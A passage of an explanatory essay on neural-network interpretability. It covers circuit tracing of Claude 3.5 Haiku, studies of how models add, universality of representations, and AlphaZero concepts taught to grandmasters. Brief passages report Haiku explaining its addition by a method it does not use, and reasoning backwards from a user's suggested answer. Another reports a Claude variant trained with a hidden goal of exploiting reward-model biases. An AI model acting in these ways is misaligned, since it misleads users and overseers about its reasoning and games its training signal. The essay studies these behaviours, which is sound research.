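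## Do large language models also work in ways their makers did not expect?

Small networks trained on a single puzzle are convenient to analyze, but people don't use them for anything else. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, learned to add numbers and write verse without anyone programming a method for either. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on how Haiku does these and several other tasks, and the researchers said many of the results surprised them.

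If people never predicted a different result, their surprise doesn't show that they guess badly. Olah recorded his prediction about Othello-GPT before he knew the answer, but people who already know a result can easily misremember what they expected. So in each of these cases, we need evidence of who expected what.

### Drawing a graph of one answer

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its neurons process each token separately, while attention heads carry information between tokens. As in InceptionV1, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the neurons with a dictionary of up to 30 million features that are easier to interpret. The dictionary is similar to a sparse autoencoder's, but they trained it to reproduce the neurons' outputs.

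For a particular prompt, the researchers work out how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer:

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two

For example, if a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it adds 2 to that feature's input. The contributions add up exactly because the researchers hold the attention heads' behaviour fixed for that prompt. They draw these contributions as a graph, remove the parts that matter least, and group similar features together. Because the graph describes the stand-in, they test it by suppressing or activating features in the real model.

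On a small 18-layer model, the best stand-in picked the same next token as the original for only 50% of test prompts, although the researchers had left out the easiest ones. On Haiku, the stand-in's error in reproducing the neurons' outputs was 21.7%. The graphs therefore include a correction for what the features miss on each prompt. This makes the stand-in's answer match the model's exactly, but nobody can interpret the corrections, and the stand-in may still reach the answer by a different route. When the researchers made the same change to the stand-in and the model, the effects were similar one layer later but differed more over further layers.

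The graphs also do not explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens. When Haiku picked "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it had copied the letter from the right option, but not how it had identified that option. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the method to explain attention.

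Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and estimate that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are among these successes, so they can show that Haiku sometimes works in a certain way, but not how often a model's methods would surprise people. The methods that are easiest to trace may also be unusually tidy.

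Other researchers can check the approach on models whose weights are public, using the software that Anthropic released in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since worked together to replicate and extend the work.

### Adding 36 and 59

When Haiku adds 36 and 59, it works out the rough size of the answer and its last digit separately:

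| Stage | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the two numbers | Near 30, near 59 | Ends in 6, ends in 9 |
| Combine them | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | A number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 |
| Describe the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

Haiku uses what the researchers call lookup table features. Like a child who has memorised that 6 + 9 = 15, the model has stored that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The closest such number to 92 is 95, which is Haiku's answer.

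Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths by suppressing features. When they suppressed the feature for "ends in 6", Haiku answered 98, which was still roughly the right size but had the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91, so the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. Suppressing the rough-size features disrupted the rough-size path but not the last-digit path.

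Haiku uses the same features outside arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found the "6 plus 9" feature active just before the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 came out in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When they replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998.

Someone could have predicted the need for a middle step without looking inside the model. A feature adds up separate contributions from the two numbers and fires if the total is high enough:

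*p*(*a*) + *q*(*b*) + *k* > 0

Suppose a feature fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, because both make 5. Then *p*(1) + *q*(4) + *k* and *p*(2) + *q*(3) + *k* are both positive. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so they have the same positive sum. At least one of them must therefore be positive, which means the feature also fires for a sum of 4 or 6. No feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, for much the same reason that no linear probe could read the colours in Othello-GPT.

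Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, mentions two other ways Haiku might have added numbers. It might have memorised a huge table of sums or used the method children learn in school. These are natural guesses, but the summary doesn't say that anyone expected either. Lindsey and colleagues do say that the overall structure was unexpected.

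This can't have been entirely unexpected by the time Ameisen and colleagues published. Five months earlier, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had asked whether language models add by a general algorithm or from memory, and concluded that they do neither. Ameisen and colleagues cite this paper and plot their features in the same way. Their own contribution was mainly the lookup table features and the connections between the steps.

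### The model's own explanation

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. That method is correct, but the researchers found no sign of it when they traced the answer in that same conversation. The graph showed the same features as before.

The researchers suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, most of which would describe carrying, and it learned to add by whatever method reduced its error at predicting the next token. If so, the explanation need not match the method. Asking the model how it adds would have predictably misled the researchers towards the method that people use.

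The gap can also appear when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In one prompt, the user asked Haiku for 5 times the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and said that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but the graph showed that it had got this number by dividing the user's answer by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Haiku's reasoning consistently led to the new one. By contrast, when Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that it did use the square root of 64, as it had written.

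The researchers say they began this experiment with a clear idea of what they might find. Because their guess was right, the example doesn't show that the model's methods are hard to predict, but it does support looking inside the model instead of trusting its explanations.

### A helix or a collection of rules?

Nikankin and colleagues studied four models, including GPT-J and two versions of Llama 3. In the Llama 3 version they focused on, about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for arithmetic. Many of these neurons follow simple rules. When the model computes 226 − 68, for example, one neuron fires because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of all numbers in that range. Another might respond because the first number is even. No single rule gives the answer, but together they favour 158. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

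They sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types of rule. When they turned off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems that the rule covers, and by less on other problems. But they chose the types by eye and acknowledge that this imposes human categories on the model.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give an account that sounds quite different. They found that three models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, represent a number *a* by a straight line and several circles:

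*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line combined with one circle makes a helix, like a coiled spring, and "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" also calls the version with four circles a helix. The paper argues that the models add by turning these circles, as small networks do in modular addition. For example, to add 36 and 59 on the circle with *T* = 10, where each increase of 1 is a turn of 36°, the model adds the angles 216° and 324°. The total is 540°, which is the same as 180°, so the answer ends in 5. On the circle with *T* = 100, each increase of 1 is a turn of 3.6°, and the two angles add up to 342°, which is the position of 95.

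In principle the second circle would be enough, but the other circles help separate neighbouring numbers, as in modular addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the circles make addition more accurate, and their preliminary tests suggest GPT-J would do considerably worse with only the line.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran it on a problem with the wrong number, then replaced its activations for that number with those the helix formula gives for the right one. The table shows how much this raised the score of the right answer. For comparison, it also shows the effect of using the real activations for the right number, and of keeping only the nine directions in which they vary most, to match the helix's nine components.

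| Problem | Real activations | Nine main directions | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

The helix does well on addition and subtraction but is worse than the nine directions on the other three. So it probably captures most of what GPT-J uses to add, but not everything the model represents about a number. Kantamneni and Tegmark also couldn't isolate the method's central step, which combines two helices into the helix for the sum.

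The two teams disagree about whether the models use an algorithm. Both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the difference isn't due to the choice of model. But much of what they found is compatible. Suppose a neuron's input rises and falls with the sum, with a period of 10 and a peak at sums ending in 5. If only the top of the wave is high enough to make the neuron fire, the neuron will seem to follow a rule for "the answer ends in 5". If the period is longer, it will seem to follow a rule about the answer's size. Ameisen and colleagues also think the accounts mostly fit together, and they describe Haiku's two paths as roughly the high- and low-precision parts of the clock method.

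The waves seem to explain a large part of how these models add, but not all of it, and researchers disagree about how much. Nikankin and colleagues consider the waves only part of a more complex mechanism. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's important neurons with fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. Haiku has features for sums beginning with 9 or 95, which waves don't describe well. Kantamneni and Tegmark also allow that the clock may be one method among several, especially in Llama3.1-8B, where the evidence for it was weaker.

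The helix study also partly supports starting from a hypothesis. The clock method had surprised people when it was found in small networks, but by the time of this study it was a reasonable guess about a larger one. The researchers included the circle with *T* = 100 partly because people count in tens.

That guess may not extend to every model. GPT-J reads 59 as a single token, but Gemma-2-9B reads it one digit at a time, so it must also combine the digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark also say that models of different sizes may learn different algorithms. All the models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and today's much stronger models may well add in other ways.

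### Planning a rhyme

The best-known surprise came when Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that produces one token at a time could do this by improvising, writing a sensible line and choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Haiku wrote a line that ended in "habit". In a random sample of 25 other poems, they activated features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended in that word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the same kind of change had no effect at any other token.

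The planned word also affected the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". Suppressing them made Haiku choose a different word, one that could lead to "habit". This is good evidence that the model was preparing for the rhyme, not just storing a guess it didn't use. But the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either Haiku doesn't always plan, or the dictionary lacks some of the features involved.

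According to Anthropic's summary, the researchers "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead". In the paper's milder account, Lindsey and colleagues began by looking for evidence of improvisation and didn't think of planning features until they saw them. They also admit that they hadn't formally registered any predictions, so their claim to have been surprised is subjective.

The team's account is plausible, since people don't usually volunteer that they set out to show the opposite of what they found. But a surprising discovery is also good publicity for a new method, and nobody outside the team can check what its members believed beforehand.

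Even if the expectation was real, it wasn't the only reasonable one. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier evidence of planning in language models and in networks that play games. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* pointed out that even a model trained only to predict the next word can predict better by anticipating later words. For example, it can't reliably choose between "a" and "an" without some information about the word that follows. Human poets often have a rhyme in mind when they start a line, so a model that guesses the rhyme early will be better at predicting the words that lead up to it.

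The poem is also an imperfect example of training finding methods people wouldn't think of, because people write couplets this way too, choosing a rhyme first and then writing towards it. The researchers had wrongly expected the model to do something simpler than a person would.

### Other guesses, right and wrong

Some results were roughly what people would have guessed. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku activates features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered Sacramento. But the graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which skips Texas. Someone looking for the two-step method would have found it, and might well have stopped before finding the direct connection.

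In a separate experiment, researchers had trained a version of Claude with a hidden goal of exploiting the known biases of the models that score its answers in training. Lindsey and colleagues found that a feature for these biases was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the topic, though they had assumed the model would represent the biases only when they were relevant. When they presented the same messages as plain text instead of conversation, the feature was active in only one of the 100.

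The rhyming and hidden-goal results are the clearest cases where the team's stated expectation was wrong. But the researchers reported their expectations afterwards and chose which cases to publish, so we can't tell from these examples how often their guesses are wrong.

### Finding the end of a line

Many documents, such as old emails and court rulings, have lines of limited width. To predict where a line will break, a model needs a count of the characters already in the line. This is easy for a person who can see the page, but the model receives only a list of tokens.

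*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) studies how Haiku decides when to start a new line. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line, which ends in "also called", has 42. The next word is either "tin" or "aluminum". Counting the space before the word, "tin" brings the total to 46 and fits, but "aluminum" brings it to 51, so the model should start a new line.

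Haiku roughly follows the obvious method for deciding whether the next word fits on a line, which is to count the characters so far, subtract the count from the line width, and compare the result with the length of the word. The way it stores the count would have been harder to guess. The researchers found ten features that are active over different ranges, such as 35 to 55 characters and 45 to 65. Together they trace out a curve that twists through about six dimensions, and each point on the curve stands for a number of characters. The curve is a compromise between a separate direction for each of 150 possible counts, which would use too many dimensions, and a single straight line, which would make nearby counts hard to tell apart.

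To find out how much room is left, attention heads rotate the curve for the current position so that it lines up with the curve for the line width. One head might line up 42 with 50, for example, and would then respond strongly whenever about eight characters remain. Several heads with different offsets together give a more precise estimate. Haiku stores this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so the final decision needs only a weighted sum:

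start a new line if (length of next word, with its space) − (characters remaining) > 0

For "aluminum" this is 9 − 8 = 1, and for "tin" it is 4 − 8 = −4. The model must therefore predict a likely next word before it determines whether to break the line, which is a small-scale version of planning a rhyme.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this by replacing the stored count with the average activations for other counts, which changed where Haiku broke the line. Removing the six dimensions seriously worsened Haiku's predictions only when the next token was a line break.

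A probe built on the assumption that the count lies along a straight line explains 98.5% of the variation, so a researcher who expected a straight line could reasonably have stopped there and missed the curve. The researchers recognised the pattern partly because they had seen similar ones before. They compare the ten features to InceptionV1's curve detectors and to "place cells" in animals' brains, which fire when the animal is in a particular location.

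This study also comes close to comparing the two approaches directly. To test whether the features were useful, the team first tried to understand line-breaking using probes and interventions but no graph, and made little progress. In hindsight, they say, they had trained their probes to look for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. Their example involves a mixture of the current position and the line width. After seeing the features, they trained new probes for the character count, and these worked well.

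This is better evidence for looking first than someone's memory of being surprised, because the same people tried both approaches on the same problem. But they mention it only in a footnote, don't say how long they tried, and had helped develop the method that worked better.

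## Do different networks divide problems up in the same way?

Olah makes two claims that are hard to reconcile. He says that people can't guess what training will find, but also that training finds natural ways of dividing up a problem, which many networks and even brains arrive at. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he suggested that "dog" is a natural category in the universe and not just a quirk of how people think, though he called this idea "wild speculation". But if networks and people both use natural categories, people should be quite good at guessing what is inside a network.

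The conflict is smaller if we separate three questions: whether different networks learn the same concepts, whether people already use those concepts, and whether people can learn them. Networks could all share a feature that nobody has a word for, and people might still understand it once they saw it.

Universality is the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar problems arrive at similar features and circuits. If it is true, what researchers learn from analysing one network will help them understand the next. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists behaviour shared by many networks as one of five reasons to expect such a theory.

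### The same detectors in networks and in mice

The classic examples come from vision. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes curve detectors in several vision models. This isn't very surprising, since neuroscientists had already found them in animals.

High-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail next to a smooth area, are a better test because the researchers hadn't expected them. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, found 15 of these neurons in one layer of InceptionV1, which together cover every orientation. They found similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, between 29% and 33% of the way through each network. They also examined the weights in several networks and found that these neurons were built the same way each time, from one group of earlier neurons that detects fine detail and another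 that detects smooth areas.

These networks had a lot in common to begin with. All of them apply the same neurons at each position in the picture, and most had learned from similar photographs, although a version of AlexNet trained on pictures of places also had some likely candidates for matching neurons. The researchers also showed matching examples instead of measuring how closely the neurons matched.

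Olah told the podcast that later work had found the same detectors in "rats or mice". Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) report something close to this in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, though they had set out to learn how much a picture can change while still exciting the same neuron.

Researchers showed mice 5,100 photographs, recorded thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, and trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's response. They then used this network to design 20 pictures for each neuron that were as different from each other as possible but should all excite it at least 85% as much as the picture that excites it most. When they showed the 20 pictures to the same mice, the average response was 75% of the response to the most exciting picture.

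Many neurons divided their patch of the image into two parts. One part responded to a fixed pattern, and the other to any piece of a certain texture. In about 77% of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons, the texture part responded to finer detail than the fixed-pattern part. The researchers also filled the objects and backgrounds in some pictures with stripes. Nearly all the neurons (99.1%) responded most to a picture containing a boundary, and for 39.2% of them the two sides of that boundary differed only in how fine the stripes were.

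However, the researchers ran the stripe test on the artificial network, not on the mice. The match with InceptionV1 is also only partial. The mouse neurons respond to a particular pattern on one side, while InceptionV1's detectors seem to respond to almost any fine detail next to almost any smooth area. Still, the resemblance is more convincing because Ding and colleagues found it during a general search. If they had set out to find high-low frequency detectors, they might have settled for a loose match.

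This example suggests how both of Olah's claims could be true. People seem to use the same kind of information, since they often see the more finely detailed region as the object and the other as the background. But most people have no concept of a high-low frequency detector. Networks may therefore resemble human brains more closely than they match the concepts people have words for, and people mostly rely on those concepts when they guess what a network will learn.

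Some networks also have neurons for individual people. Neuroscientists found a neuron in a patient's brain that responded to the actress Halle Berry, and Olah's team at OpenAI found similar neurons in CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. Olah says every such network they looked at had a neuron for Donald Trump, which responded to pictures of his face and to the word "Trump". Some also had one for Obama or Clinton, but Trump was the only person with a neuron in all of them.

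Networks can share a feature because their training data share a subject, even when that subject doesn't seem to be a natural division of the universe. Olah, for example, explains the Donald Trump feature by saying that Trump was a very hot topic at the time. The same explanation could apply to features for dogs.

### Do better models become more alike?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed more broadly that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of a deeper reality. The hypothesis predicts that models will become more alike as they improve, even if one learns from pictures and another from text.

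*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) lists several proposed reasons for convergence. One is that training tends to find simple representations. Another is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so models that can do more have fewer options.

To compare a language model with a vision model, researchers take pictures with captions and give the pictures to one and the captions to the other. For each item, they find the *k* items whose activations are closest to it in each model, and count how many are on both lists:

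overlap = average of (neighbours on both lists) / *k*

With 1,024 items and *k* = 10, two unrelated models would score about 0.01 (10/1,023). Huh and colleagues found that better language models overlapped more with vision models, but they noted that the score reached only about 0.16, so even the best pairs shared fewer than two of the ten neighbours on average.

Other measures compare the whole arrangement of the items. These can be misleading, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed. One popular measure, centred kernel alignment, compares the two models' tables of how similar every item is to every other. If a model uses *d* numbers for each of *n* items, and *d* is much larger than *n*, even random numbers will make each item look similar only to itself. Two such tables look alike although they have nothing to do with each other.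 For random numbers, the score is roughly

*d* / (*n* + *d*)

This value is 0.16 when *d* is 0.19 times *n* and 0.89 when *d* is eight times *n*, the smallest and largest ratios among the models that Gröger and colleagues compared. Real activations are less random, so the effect is smaller for them, but larger models can still seem more alike just because they are wider.

Depth causes a similar problem, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a high score, and two 40-layer models give 1,600.

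To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures no longer went with their captions, and repeated the whole comparison many times. They took the score *τ* that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time, and calculated

corrected score = (score − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*)

with anything below zero counted as zero. If a pair of models scores 0.6 but shuffled data can easily reach 0.5, the corrected score is 0.2.

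They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table shows how strongly a language model's similarity to vision models correlated with its ability.

| Measure | What it compares | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred kernel alignment | Whole arrangement | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Whole arrangement | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | Ten nearest items | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

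So better models do increasingly place the same items close together, but most of the evidence that their whole arrangements converge disappears. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker version, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, which covers only which items are close to each other. They found the same pattern with video.

The weaker version leaves room for large differences. Suppose one model places three items at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 100. Each item has the same nearest neighbour in both models, but the third item is much farther from the others in the second. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, rank kinds of agreement by how much each requires. They point out that the Platonic hypothesis is about agreement near the top of this ranking, while the evidence for it comes from near the bottom.

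*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that comparisons like the one in the table change two things at once. Neighbour overlap looks only at nearby items and also ignores exact distances, so it's unclear which makes it hold up better. Gröger compared exact distances between nearby items only and found no agreement after correction. This suggests that ignoring exact distances matters, and that models might still agree about the large-scale structure in some looser sense. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what exactly the models are converging to.

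Even a perfect overlap wouldn't prove universality in Olah's sense. Two models could both put pictures of dogs close together, one because it detects fur and the other because it detects snouts. Researchers would still have to look at the models' features and circuits to find out whether they match.

### Same output, different workings

Networks that do the same task can be organised differently inside. The two skull-drawing networks described earlier are an extreme case because their outputs are almost identical. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while such changes in the network trained by gradient descent mostly distorted the picture. The researchers call the second kind of organisation a "fractured entangled representation".

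A task alone therefore doesn't determine how a network does it. But these two networks came from very different processes, so comparing them doesn't show that two networks trained by gradient descent will differ from each other. Drawing one picture is also about as narrow as a task can be. If models become more alike because few representations work for many tasks, we should least expect this to happen in networks with only one task.

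Small networks trained on modular addition allow a better comparison because researchers can train hundreds of them in the same way. These networks learn different frequencies but arguably share a general method, so universality may hold only for the method, not for details such as frequency.

### Would any intelligent system have the concept of a dog?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is closer to what Olah said about dogs. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, developed it from the observation that most details of a thing don't matter to anything far away. For example, a gas contains a huge number of molecules, but its temperature and pressure are enough to predict most of its effects on its surroundings. The hypothesis is that the world is full of such summaries, and that any system that learns to predict the world efficiently will find roughly the same ones, whether that system is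 a person or a neural network.

Wentworth and David Lorell later made this more precise. In simplified form, a summary *S* of two parts of the world, *X* and *Y*, should meet two conditions. Once you know *S*, learning about *X* should tell you nothing more about *Y*:

P(*X*, *Y*, given *S*) = P(*X*, given *S*) × P(*Y*, given *S*)

You should also be able to work out *S* from either part alone. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time, and two people watch separate sets of 500 flips. Each will usually estimate the chance of heads to within about two percentage points, so they will roughly agree. The chance of heads is a natural summary of the flips, but the result of the 37th flip isn't. Similarly, two people who have never seen the same dog can have much the same concept of a dog.

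This hypothesis makes a stronger prediction about human concepts than the Platonic one. If many human concepts are natural summaries, capable networks should have them too, however they arrange their activations. But this prediction is hard to test on most networks because they learn from text, captions or labels that people wrote. A network trained to predict people's words would learn people's categories even if those were arbitrary.

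AlphaZero avoids this problem because it was trained without human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could detect many human chess concepts in its activations. A method that used no human labels also found several patterns that people could interpret. Probes can't show that AlphaZero uses these concepts, but the overlap can't have come from copying people. This is probably the best evidence here that people and networks can arrive at the same concepts independently.

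By contrast, a study of another chess network found that human concepts were harder to detect in the network's later layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed an 18-layer transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching through possible moves. They tested for six concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). In layers 2 to 5, their probes were right about 70–85% of the time. By layer 15 this had fallen to 50–65%, when guessing would give 50%. They conclude that the network's later layers "drift toward alien representations".

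One less dramatic explanation is that later layers have to choose a move, and the network may no longer need a concept once it has taken it into account. The most flexible probe also did worse than the simpler ones, which suggests that the probes were part of the problem. It had about 81,000 numbers to consider for each position and at most 1,500 ordinary positions to learn from. The probes were also less accurate on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. With the best method, accuracy for knight outposts fell from 84% to 72%. But the network plays Chess960 far less well, so it may have learned less about those positions.

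### Patterns that people do not notice

Networks most clearly agree with each other but not with people on adversarial examples. These are pictures that someone has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, to make a classifier get them wrong. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that these pictures fool classifiers because classifiers use real patterns in the data that people don't see.

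In one experiment, researchers made invisible changes to photographs of dogs until a classifier identified them as frogs, and then labelled them "frog". They altered photographs of cats and relabelled them "deer" in the same way, and so on through ten categories, so every label looked wrong to a person. They trained a new classifier only on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs. It got about 44% right, compared with 10% for guessing. A classifier that had learned to use the visible animals would have got almost everything wrong, so the invisible changes must have contained patterns that help to identify frogs and the other categories.

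Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others too. Ilyas and colleagues argue that this happens because different networks learn the same patterns that people don't notice. If so, universality makes human guesses about what networks learn less reliable, because researchers could find that several networks agree and still not know what the networks are detecting.

Later work has weakened both parts of this account. Ang Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that the patterns are mostly useless to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of images. Networks trained on labels may therefore share patterns that other networks don't. In the same year, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two slightly altered versions of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Neither version showed a cat, but people chose the one altered to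 look like a cat to a classifier more often than they would have by chance. So people can be sensitive to these patterns without being aware of them.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Even if a network has concepts that people lack, people might be able to learn them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find such concepts and teach them to four of the world's best chess players, including current and former world champions.

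When AlphaZero considers a position, it compares possible sequences of moves. The researchers took the sequence it preferred and some that it rejected, and recorded its activations at each step. They then looked for a direction **v** with few non-zero entries that satisfied

**v** · **z**⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻

at every step, where **z**⁺ is the list of activations for the preferred sequence and **z**⁻ the list for a rejected one. (In some cases they reversed the inequality, since a plan may aim to avoid something.) A direction like this might represent AlphaZero's reason for choosing the plan, and nobody has to name that reason first.

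Most of these directions were of little use, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. They first checked whether a concept could be taught to a weaker player, an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions involving the concept. They trained the earlier version on some of these positions and tested it on others. It learned more from these positions than from random ones in AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the directions.

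They then checked for novelty by comparing AlphaZero's activations on its own games with its activations on games between grandmasters. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than the patterns from the grandmasters' games did, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 out of 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

Each grandmaster first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

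| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but the published counts give at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain would still be statistically significant with that larger error.

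In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened the protection around Black's king, which later let White sacrifice the queen for a knight and a bishop. White is better after this sacrifice, but would be lost if the pawn had not moved. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination was unusual.

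The experiment doesn't show that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts, because they may just have learned that AlphaZero's answers tend to be counterintuitive and started to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think such experienced players would be less prone to it. The researchers could have tested for it by having some grandmasters study random positions from AlphaZero's games, as they did with the weaker version of AlphaZero. With only four players and a few puzzles each, differences in the puzzles' difficulty could also have affected the scores. The researchers describe the result as a proof of concept.

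The grandmasters also learned from examples rather than explanations. Schut and colleagues say that it's hard to label the concepts without oversimplifying them, and that it isn't immediately clear what two puzzles for the same concept have in common. A chess player can benefit from a concept without being able to define it, but a researcher who wants to predict what a network will do in a new situation needs to know what the concept is.

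## Can any method be free of preconceptions?

The researchers who searched AlphaZero for new chess concepts didn't have to name the concepts in advance, but they did have to assume that a concept is a direction in the activations with few non-zero entries. If AlphaZero had stored its concepts some other way, the search would have missed them. The need for such assumptions is a problem for the advice to look at a network before deciding what to look for. According to a long tradition in the philosophy of science, nobody can follow it literally, because every observation depends on some prior idea of what matters.

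In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), Karl Popper recalled showing physics students in Vienna that observation requires some prior idea of what to look for. He told them to observe carefully and write down what they had observed, and they asked what he wanted them to observe.

In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), Norwood Russell Hanson imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the same dawn. Tycho, who believed the sun goes round the earth, sees the sun come up. Kepler sees the horizon roll away from a stationary sun. Hanson called observation "theory-laden". Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that a shared theory also affects which questions and instruments scientists take seriously.

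But Tycho and Kepler could have agreed on how high the sun was at a given moment. Kepler worked out the orbit of Mars from Tycho's measurements, and the result helped discredit Tycho's own system. So theory-laden observations can still be evidence against the observer's own theory.

In a 1997 article, the historian Friedrich Steinle distinguished testing a theory from exploratory experiments, which are closer to what Olah has in mind. In an exploratory experiment, researchers vary one condition after another to find out which ones matter, often before anyone has the concepts to state a theory. They still have to choose what to vary, but the experiment doesn't depend on a particular prediction.

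Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, apply the objection to neural networks, warning that researchers who divide a network into parts may rely on unexamined assumptions about what makes a good explanation, even if they regard the work as purely empirical. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, because researchers don't see a feature directly but posit it to explain what they do see. Olah's advice therefore can't be followed literally. But the objection doesn't show that all methods are equally biased, so we need to examine the assumptions a particular tool depends on and whether anyone would notice if they were false.

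### What a sparse autoencoder assumes

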